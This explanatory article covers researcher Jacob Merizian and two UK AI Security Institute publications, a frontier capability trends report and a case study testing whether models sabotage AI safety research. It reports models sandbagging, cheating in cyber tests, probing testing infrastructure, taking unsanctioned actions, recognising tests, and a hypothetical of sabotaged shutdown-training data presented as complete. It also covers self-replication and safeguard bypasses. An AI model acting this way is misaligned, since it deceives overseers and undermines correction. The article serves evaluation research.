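# Jacob Merizian's work at the UK AI Security Institute: the Frontier AI Trends Report and the alignment evaluation case study

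## Jacob Merizian, the AI Security Institute and the two reports

Jacob Merizian is a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies and tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He is credited on two of its publications. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) surveys what frontier models have become able to do since the institute began testing them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) is much narrower and examines whether four models would secretly do a bad job when asked to help with AI safety research.

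The main public account of his career is a two-sentence biography on the *Jacob Merizian* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers where he is a mentor. In it he describes himself as a research scientist and workstream lead at AISI, without naming the workstream. His earlier research was in high-performance computing, language model pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally) and hardware-enabled governance (the use of computer chip features to check or enforce rules about AI). The page gave this account in December 2025. He was still listed as an author when the case study came out in April 2026, but no later statement of his post has been found.

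*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) is one of Merizian's interpretability papers. It came out of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and he is the sixth of eleven authors. The paper is about which basic unit to use when describing how a network works. The usual candidates were single neurons and "directions", which are weighted combinations of neurons. Single neurons make poor units because many of them respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions are also flawed, because just scaling up the activity along a direction can change how later layers process it. The paper proposes using regions of the input space instead. A neuron of the common ReLU type is either on or off for any given input, so it draws a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs.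 Together, the neurons divide that space into many-sided regions (polytopes), and within each region the whole network reduces to a single linear transformation plus a constant. Black, Sharkey and colleagues argued that these regions track meaning better than directions do, but conceded that polytopes are far harder to reason about.

Merizian's published work at AISI has mostly concerned testing. He is one of nine people behind *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues), a research update on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test to hide a capability. He is also tenth of thirteen authors on *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a paper about detecting it. Two of that paper's authors, Taylor and Bloom, later wrote an informal summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, in which they warned that their commentary might not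 reflect the views of everyone on the paper. The same caution applies to the two reports discussed here. Merizian has made no known public statement of his own view of either, so their findings and judgements belong to the authors jointly.

### The institute and its access to models

The British government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's *About* page lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express, puts the total staff slightly lower, at roughly 100. It also compares the institute's £360 million in government money with the about $10 million that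 its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive in 2026.

AISI, which is not a regulator, describes three channels of influence in *Our Research Agenda*: it briefs the British government and its allies on what frontier models can do, helps turn research findings into shared standards, and acts as an independent technical partner to the companies that build the models. As a technical partner, it tests a company's model, tells the company what went wrong and suggests how to fix it. The agenda covers cyber attacks, misuse of chemistry and biology, crime, manipulation of people, and the broader effects of AI on society. It also covers autonomous systems, because a model might act harmfully without meaningful human oversight. In this area, the institute studies whether models could get round the controls on them and whether they have any tendency to try.

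AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. According to the New York Times article, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

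The need for developers' agreement also limits what the institute can examine. Anyone can query a model that is already on sale, but the institute can see an unfinished version, or the reasoning that a developer normally hides from customers, only if the developer allows it. In the case study, Souly and colleagues had a pre-release snapshot of one Anthropic model and could read the full reasoning of all the Anthropic models they tested, but they did not have that access for OpenAI's GPT-5. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". That seems right, but the companies still have a large say in how much the institute gets to see.

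The institute also keeps the details of its most dangerous test tasks secret. This is a sensible way to prevent misuse, but it means nobody else can rerun those tests and check the numbers.

### Authorship and dates

The first alignment results came out in November 2025 in *Investigating models for misalignment*, a post on UK AISI's website. It covered three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The Trends Report followed on 18 December 2025. The full case study, which added GPT-5, appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 1 April 2026, though all four models date from 2025.

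The November post and the case study list the same five people in the same order: Alexandra Souly, Robert Kirk, Merizian, Abby D'Cruz and Xander Davies. In the case study, Souly's and Kirk's names carry asterisks, which usually mark joint lead authors. Davies leads the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, and the institute files the case study under that team's work. Machine learning papers often list authors by size of contribution, with a senior colleague last, so Merizian's third place probably indicates a substantial part. This is only an inference from custom, as neither publication lists who designed the scenarios, wrote the software or read the transcripts.

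The Trends Report gives even less information about what Merizian contributed. UK AISI lists 66 contributors without roles, roughly in alphabetical order of first name, which puts Merizian 24th, between Jacob Arbeid and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer. All five people who wrote the case study are on the list. The report's chapter on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems is the part closest to his other published work, but nothing in the document ties him to that chapter or any other.

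The two publications also differ in scope. For the Trends Report, the institute drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems to show the general direction of progress rather than to rank particular models or companies. The case study covers four named models and essentially one question.

### Testing what a model can do and what it will do

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and memory so that it can work in several steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is an example. The scaffold sends the model standing instructions and the user's request. The model writes out some reasoning and then a call to a tool, perhaps one that opens a file. The scaffold opens the file and returns its contents to the model, which then calls another tool. This repeats until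 the job is finished or the model stops.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including every message, tool call and tool output. In most of the case study's testing, researchers or a second model acting as a grader read the trajectories and decide what happened.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when asked. In its research agenda, UK AISI gives an example from its work on autonomous systems in which success is fairly easy to define. The AI system must covertly copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while also completing a legitimate task, without a second model that acts as judge detecting the theft.

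An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what it is meant to do when it has the chance to do otherwise. In one scenario that Souly and colleagues built, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has to produce training data that will make another model less inclined to preserve itself. The scenario tests whether the model, without being asked to cheat, writes poor data and presents it as good, which would change the other model less than the researchers intended.

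Both examples involve underhand behaviour, but a model could pass the first test, showing that it can deceive a monitor, and still work honestly in the second.

UK AISI calls the second kind of test "a significantly harder scientific problem". Testers can't just ask for the behaviour, because a model that sabotages a task when told to is only being obedient. They have to construct a situation in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave and some conceivable reason to take it, then leave the choice to the model. Too much pressure may itself cause the misbehaviour, while with none at all testers may watch many uneventful runs and learn very little.

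The result is also hard to interpret. Poor work may be sabotage, but it may equally be a misunderstanding or a reasonable judgement that the grader doesn't share. A chain of thought helps distinguish these because it may contain the model's reason for a choice, so the lack of access to GPT-5's reasoning matters.

One successful theft in the capability test shows that the model can do it, at least under those conditions. But a hundred honest runs in the alignment test could come from a model that never sabotages research or from one that does so only when it is confident of getting away with it. More runs and more varied scenarios reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

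The last difficulty is that the model may notice it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This usually does little harm in a capability test, because the testers want the model to try its hardest anyway. It can invalidate an alignment test, because a model that recognises an artificial situation may behave well only because it is being tested, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of what it would do in real use. A scaffold for capability testing therefore mainly needs to help the model show its full ability, while one for alignment testing has to look like an ordinary working environment, including the available tools and the wording of files and error messages.

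The problem also partly applies to capability testing. A score understates a model's ability if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Every capability figure therefore depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that the model did not sandbag. That assumption may well be safe for most of the models tested so far, but a capability test alone cannot establish that.

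## Measuring what frontier models can do: the Frontier AI Trends Report

For the Trends Report, which is mostly about capability, UK AISI pooled its test results on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Before the report, it had shared most of its findings only within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government intends to use the report in policy decisions and dealings with developers, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

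### How the institute produced the numbers

The simplest tests are sets of questions or puzzles that software can mark. In cyber security these are usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text. In longer tasks, the model produces a whole piece of work, such as written instructions for a laboratory experiment, which other language models mark against a rubric. In agent tasks, the model works through an open-ended environment using a scaffold. A few studies measure people instead, comparing those who have help from an AI model with those who have only the internet.

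Each model normally attempted each task ten times. A model that succeeds three times out of ten scores 0.3 on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. UK AISI calculated the error bars by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the standard error would be 0.4/√25 = 0.08, or eight percentage points, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

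Most of the charts plot a best-so-far line, which shows the highest score any model had reached by a given date and so can never fall. This is useful for seeing what the best available model can do, but it doesn't show how far behind the others are. The line is probably also slightly too high, because it takes the largest of several noisy scores. A smaller problem is that UK AISI plots each model at its original release date, although it tested a later version of some models from before 2025. Some early scores may therefore be too high for their dates, which would make progress look slower than it was.

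The charts don't name models or companies, so outsiders can't compare a point on a chart with the same model's score on a public test.

The chemistry and biology charts show scores relative to an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. On the biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38%. The best model in 2025 scored 60% higher than that, or about 61% (0.38 × 1.6 = 0.608), which is about 23 percentage points above the experts.

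### Cyber and software tasks

UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 the best models completed less than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by the time of the report they completed 50%. The report's glossary defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience, although its summary of milestones says less than one year. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

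That last result was soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The percentage may be based on few tasks, since a 70-task version of the suite that the institute used later that year had only eight at expert level. But no model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025, so the change is large even if the number of tasks was small.

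Another measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. UK AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks at a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter. At eight months per doubling, the horizon would have grown about 11-fold from early 2023 to mid-2025 (about 28 months, or 3.5 doublings).

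The report's endpoints are much rougher, at under ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. Growth from six minutes to 68 would fit them, as would growth from nine to 102. They imply only that the length grew more than sixfold, which means it doubled at least every 11 months or so. This is consistent with the eight-month estimate but isn't precise enough to confirm it.

By February 2026 the institute had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. An eight-month doubling time multiplies task length by about 2.8 a year, and a 4.7-month doubling time by about 5.9. The new figure is for an 80% success rate, but this doesn't explain the change, because the earlier estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%. Leaving out the years before late 2024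 may explain part of it.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new trend or a one-off jump, and its tests are no longer hard enough to find out. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

Outside estimates also point to faster growth than the Trends Report did. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus and AISI both borrowed their method from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons, so their estimates are not fully independent and probably share any general flaw in the method.

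All these estimates also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's mid-2026 study *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gain more from the higher limit than older ones, so it also makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but it understates both what the newest ones can do and how fast they are improving.

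Real attacks involve many steps that depend on each other, while short exercises test one skill at a time, so UK AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In the Trends Report, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of one range but rarely the second or third. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had completed a whole range in three of ten attempts. The range was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts and also finished a second range that no model had solved before. However, the ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence of a threat to small, weakly defended networks but provide little evidence about well-defended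 ones.

Progress on software tasks was similar. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of tasks that would take a human at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. AISI calculates from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, so the 40% figure is probably well out of date.

A model can also score too high by cheating. The institute defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model it checked cheated in some of its cyber tests, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not the target. One test was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try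 to get into the institute's testing infrastructure.

More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training affects cheating more than ability does. AISI says its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability results and that, as far as it knows, no cheating in them has gone undetected. This offers some reassurance about the Trends Report, although reviewers cannot discount cheating they fail to recognise.

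### Chemistry and biology

Models first beat the PhD-level baseline on biology questions at the start of 2024. The first model outscored experts at troubleshooting failed experiments in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model that UK AISI tested could do so. The best scored roughly 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. In late 2024 models began to write experimental instructions that scored as feasible on a ten-point scale, and the institute confirmed some of these in a laboratory. Models were weaker at designing plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering). They could find the component sequences but struggled to join them in the right order.

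The list of posts on AISI's website, which runs to 26 October 2026, includes no later comparison with PhD holders. It matters more whether a model's good answers help an untrained person do laboratory work.

The report has two pieces of evidence on this. One is a study in which non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This compares odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The effect is large, but the study only measured how well people wrote the instructions.

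As a second piece of evidence, UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give the number of participants, their success rates or the results of any comparison group. Heavier use also may not have caused the success, since keener participants might both ask more questions and work more carefully.

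A larger public trial found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

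The AI group did do somewhat better on some measures. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a substantial one.

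The cell-growing result shows why a comparison group matters. More than two thirds of the novices with AI succeeded, but so did more than half of those without it. The statement that novices "can succeed" with a model's help could be true even if the model made little difference.

But the trial doesn't refute the institute's finding. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few people finishing, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They found no significant link between heavier use of the models and success at growing cells, but that estimate was also very imprecise. The trial is a fair test of the period the report covers because participants used mid-2025 models, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to what 2026 models could add.

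Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because novices learn manual technique better by watching it than by reading about it. The biology results are a good example of the "evaluation gap" described in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by more than 100 experts. According to the report, benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

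### Safeguards and open models

A model's capabilities matter less for misuse if its safeguards stop people from using them. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and each method worked across a range of harmful requests. But the effort required rose steeply for some systems. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, about a fortyfold increase.

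This comparison shows what a determined company can achieve, but it does not represent the industry average. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and basic, widely known attacks worked on other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Expert hours may become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems.

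Safeguards are weakest on models that anyone can download and modify, because users can remove them. The lag between these open models and the best closed ones therefore indicates how long a dangerous ability stays behind a company's controls. The Trends Report used outside data to put this lag at four to eight months. The lower figure comes from a general index of benchmarks and the higher one from METR's time horizons. UK AISI suggested that the figures may differ because developers tune open models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or because open models handle long tasks less well.

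AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open and closed models at four to seven months in July 2026. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched a closed model from February on short cyber tasks and one from the previous November on the simulated networks. AISI's cyber tests had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on that measure. The Trends Report's estimate of four to eight months covered general ability, so comparing it with the July figure doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

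The lag could also widen again. The two closed models that GLM-5.2 matched did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which made the largest recent jumps. Another open model, Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It still performed significantly below the newest frontier models in a joint British and American test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

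### Loss of control and social effects

The chapter on loss of control covers two abilities that would help a model escape human control: copying itself to other computers and sandbagging. UK AISI measured the first with 11 of the 20 tests in its RepliBench suite, which break self-replication into parts such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. The success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025.

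The tasks are simplified. Models did best on the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. A real attempt would require completing every stage in sequence without anyone noticing, so a 60% average across separate tests doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. It also isn't evidence that a model would try. The institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication, and its list of later posts shows no newer RepliBench results.

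UK AISI found that some models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitoring. To see whether models did this unprompted, it ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. The monitor found no model reasoning about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

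This is weaker evidence than the number of transcripts suggests, because the search depended on models revealing their sandbagging in writing. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a December 2025 experiment in which testers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from honest ones. In the July 2026 cheating study, models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and something similar could be true of sandbagging. That same month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 engaged in another kind of unprompted misconduct, taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's cyber tests.

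The report also covers effects on ordinary users. Larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation, and the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

### The report's stated limits

UK AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It also acknowledges that controlled tasks leave out much of what determines real-world success, including cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems.

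The institute thinks it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often couldn't retrain them for a task, didn't give them as much computing power as they could use and didn't always build a suitable scaffold. Its experiments support this. Two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Task refusals and faulty tools may also have lowered some scores. The institute found both when it reviewed 6,390 test transcripts for a separate study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

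These caveats are somewhat at odds with the UK government's promise, in its factsheet, of a "clear, authoritative picture of what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do". The report is much better at showing what models can do than what they cannot, because a failure may only show that the testers gave the model too few tokens or a poor scaffold.

The institute planned regular editions, but no second one appears in its list of posts up to late October 2026. There is no known detailed critique by outside researchers, who would have trouble writing one without the tasks or the names of the models. The institute has instead published updates as separate posts, many of them on cyber security, and these usually name the models.

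## Building a realistic test of research sabotage

The case study addresses the threat of research sabotage, in which a model secretly does research work badly. AI companies already give models research tasks and will probably give them more. In its post on the first results, UK AISI gives examples of what a model might do: weaken a safety guardrail, put a subtle bug into a system that oversees other models, or poison the training data for the company's next model.

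The institute also suggests that training might teach a model to preserve or extend its own capabilities, or those of its successors, even when its developers want something else. Such a model would have a motive to sabotage research that limits it. If nobody noticed, the developers would go on to build more powerful models, believing that their safety measures worked.

Souly and colleagues tested for research sabotage by having a second model simulate the files, the experimental results and the co-worker asking for help. The target models never worked on a real company's research.

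### How Petri runs a test

The simulation runs on Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the tool automates much of the work of building an alignment evaluation, which takes so long by hand that testers may be able to test only a few behaviours. AISI had already used a pre-release version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A run begins when the evaluator model receives a scenario description in ordinary English. The evaluator plans the test and prepares everything the target model will see: its standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools and a first message from a supposed user. The target replies, perhaps by calling a tool that opens a file. The file doesn't exist, so the evaluator invents its contents and returns them as the tool's output. The exchange continues until the evaluator ends it or reaches a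 limit on the number of turns. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript.

The evaluator can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach, which starts a new branch. Only the evaluator keeps a record of the abandoned branch, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a guide to the current version. If the target refuses a blunt request, for example, the evaluator can go back and phrase it more gently, and the target has no record of the first attempt.

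Souly and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator throughout because it seemed the best of the models they tried early on. It was also one of the four targets, so in some runs one copy of the model tested another.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has since added 70 scenarios and a classifier that checks each of the evaluator's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. The classifier and edits to the older scenarios together reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the edits also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some target models missed them.

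Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026 with an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside the real scaffold of a product such as Claude Code. Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI evaluation tools, so that people would see its results as neutral. AISI's red team now works on Petri with Meridian Labs, according to the non-profit's *Inspect Petri*.

### A scaffold modelled on Claude Code

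The original Petri left the evaluator to invent most of the scenario, which it often did badly. Souly and colleagues found that it could make up implausibly convenient tools, return obviously fake output and play an unconvincing user. Anthropic had noticed similar problems. Some simulated messages were dated 2024, and a model trained on later data could recognise that they couldn't come from live use. The evaluator's wording was another giveaway, because its user messages contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as a large collection of real human chats.

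AISI took some of these decisions away from the evaluator by building a scaffold that imitates Claude Code as Anthropic might run it for its own researchers. The team intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and learned from them which tools the product gives a model, when it sends requests and how it manages the model's context during a long job. The team then wrote a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools to match.

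The evaluator still writes the user's messages and makes up the tool outputs, so realism depends partly on how well it can imitate a working codebase. Dish supplies the product's real system prompt and tool definitions, but the evaluator still invents most of the outputs, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*.

### Building a scenario

In every scenario the target has to improve, change or monitor a subject model. Souly and colleagues made four choices to define each one.

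The first is the research motivation, the behaviour the research is about. Safety-relevant motivations include making a model less likely to raise false alarms about wrongdoing, reducing its self-preservation and changing its values. General ones include improving its mathematics and reducing faulty tool calls.

Souly and colleagues designed the safety-relevant motivations to provoke unusual behaviour, based on how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of the Opus 4.5 snapshot had behaved. The scenarios are therefore more a stress test for Claude models than a sample of ordinary safety research. They may be a weaker test of GPT-5 because its behaviour did not guide the design.

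The research activity is the task the target does, such as writing artificial training data, summarising experiments on different versions of a model, or choosing a monitor to flag suspicious activity among real users.

The third choice is whether there is a replacement threat, meaning that the subject model is the target itself. The two have the same name in scenarios with this threat, while the subject is an "experimental candidate model" in the others. Souly and colleagues point out that the target might still assume the candidate model will replace it, so the two kinds of scenario are not completely separate.

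The last choice, autonomy, is whether the target helps a user interactively or works alone until it calls a tool to report that it has finished. When it works alone, the evaluator supplies only tool outputs and, if the target stops early, a standard reminder.

Suppose the motivation is to reduce self-preservation, the activity is writing training data, the subject is the target itself and a user is present. The following details are invented, but they fit the design. The evaluator plays a researcher who wants 50 examples that will teach the model to accept being shut down. The target opens a folder of earlier examples, which the evaluator makes up, and then writes its own. An honest set would include hard cases, such as a shutdown order that arrives halfway through important work. To sabotage the set, the target might cover only easy cases, or include answers that sound cooperative but justify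 delay, while assuring the researcher that the set is complete.

If the target refuses, the evaluator can go back and, for instance, explain the purpose of the research more fully. Afterwards, a grader model compares the work with a description of good and bad performance for that scenario. The team had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune the grader on, so people read the transcripts and made the final judgment.

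The main results use five sets of scenarios:

| Scenario set | Motivation | Replacement threat | Evaluator pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Research | Safety-relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Safety Research, No Threat | Safety-relevant | No | Yes |
| General Research | General | Yes | Yes |
| General Research, No Pressure | General | Yes | No |
| General Research, No Pressure, No Threat | General | No | No |

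Comparing the first two sets shows the effect of the replacement threat, and comparing the first with the third shows the effect of the motivation. The team tested autonomous work only with the safety-relevant motivations.

"Pressure" refers to the evaluator's instructions, which normally tell it to get the target to sabotage the task secretly. The evaluator must therefore convince the target that the task is against its interests without provoking a refusal. In the general scenarios, it sometimes did this by making harmless tasks objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of helping students learn. Souly and colleagues therefore removed the instruction from two of the general sets, along with the descriptions of misaligned behaviour to look for.

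They kept the pressure in both safety-relevant sets. Because the evaluator was trying to bring about sabotage, it is more informative when a target doesn't sabotage the work. But the pressure also makes refusal rates in these sets a poor guide to how often the models would refuse ordinary requests.

### Counting branches

If the target mentions a test in one branch of a run but not in the next, the run could reasonably count either way. Souly and colleagues therefore use three measures: whether a behaviour occurred on the last branch, whether it occurred on any branch, and the share of branches on which it occurred.

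In a hypothetical run with three branches, the target remarks on the first branch that the request looks like a test, so the evaluator goes back. On the second, the target says the same and refuses. On the third, it does the work without comment. For evaluation awareness, the run scores 0 if only the last branch counts, 1 if a single branch showing the behaviour is enough, and 2/3 if the branches are averaged. The corresponding scores for refusal are 0, 1 and 1/3.

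A second run might have only one branch, on which the target never mentions a test. Across the two runs, the same behaviour then gives a rate of evaluation awareness of 0% by last branch, 50% by any branch and 33% by the average.

The team compared its scaffold with the original Petri using the last branch, because this shows how well each can eventually produce a conversation that doesn't make the target suspicious. This measure of realism is generous, since the evaluator often goes back because the target has become suspicious. The evaluator may also stop at a branch where it overlooked the target's suspicion, although Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be minor.

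For sabotage, they report whether the grader flagged any branch. This makes sense when a single case would matter, but it gives a target with more branches more chances to be flagged. Autonomous runs probably have fewer branches, because the evaluator must send at least five reminders before it may go back after a refusal.

### Checking the realism

A model may suspect it is being tested because something in its surroundings looks fake, such as tool output that no real program would produce, or because the task itself is strange. Souly and colleagues call these environment-driven and task-driven awareness. They tried to measure the two separately because a better scaffold can reduce environment-driven awareness but has little effect on the task-driven kind.

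The team used records of AISI staff working with Claude Code as a sample of real use. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the team ran these tasks through both the original Petri and its own scaffold. Because the real and simulated trajectories involved the same kinds of task, any difference a model could detect should come mainly from the environment. The team also ran the sabotage scenarios through both scaffolds.

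The team then asked models to spot the tests in two ways. In the pairwise comparison, a model reads two trajectories in random order and says which is more likely to be a test, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In post-hoc questioning, the team loads one trajectory into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, and asks whether the trajectory was a test. Both methods measure prompted evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise a test when asked, and a model may have this ability without raising the subject unprompted.

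In the pairwise comparison on ordinary tasks, the Opus 4.5 snapshot did best, identifying the simulated trajectory 62% of the time. Most of the models scored below 50%, which is reassuring if they were close to 50%. A score far below that would suggest that a model could detect a difference but was mistaking which trajectory was simulated. Similarly, when questioned afterwards, models called real and simulated work a test at about the same rate.

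The scaffold also improved on the original Petri. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage trajectories from the two, it judged AISI's less test-like 74% of the time.

But every model the team checked still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. In their reasoning, the models often pointed out that the situations were sensitive and high-stakes, unlike the everyday coding in AISI's records. When the team questioned the models afterward, AISI's scaffold only slightly reduced how often they called these scenarios tests, and the rate remained high.

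These results apply only to the three Claude models. Souly and colleagues write in their summary that "all models" failed to reliably distinguish the scaffold's trajectories from real use, but they note beneath the charts that they did not test GPT-5 in this way. The omission matters because a scaffold that imitates an Anthropic product could look less natural to an OpenAI model.

A smaller problem is that all the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model had produced its own simulated trajectories. The Opus models were therefore comparing their own work with Sonnet 4.5's, and differences in style could have helped or misled them. This may not have mattered much. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that changing the target model did not notably affect how well a judge spotted tests, although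 they tried only one scenario and two target models.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious. If a real request to reduce a model's self-preservation would look just as suspicious, the model should behave similarly in both cases. There is some evidence that real requests can look suspicious, since Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. It is less certain that the model would behave similarly, because a model that worked inside a company for months might gather evidence that its situation was real, which a short simulation could not provide.

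Later research supports AISI's general approach but suggests that its realism result is fragile. Kissane and colleagues measured how often a judge mistook a simulated trajectory for the real one, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. By this measure, AISI's result for the Opus 4.5 snapshot is 38%. Giving the evaluator real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero, and rewriting the scenario raised it only to 19.3%. The main sign that this scenario was simulated was the task itself, as in AISI's sabotage scenarios.

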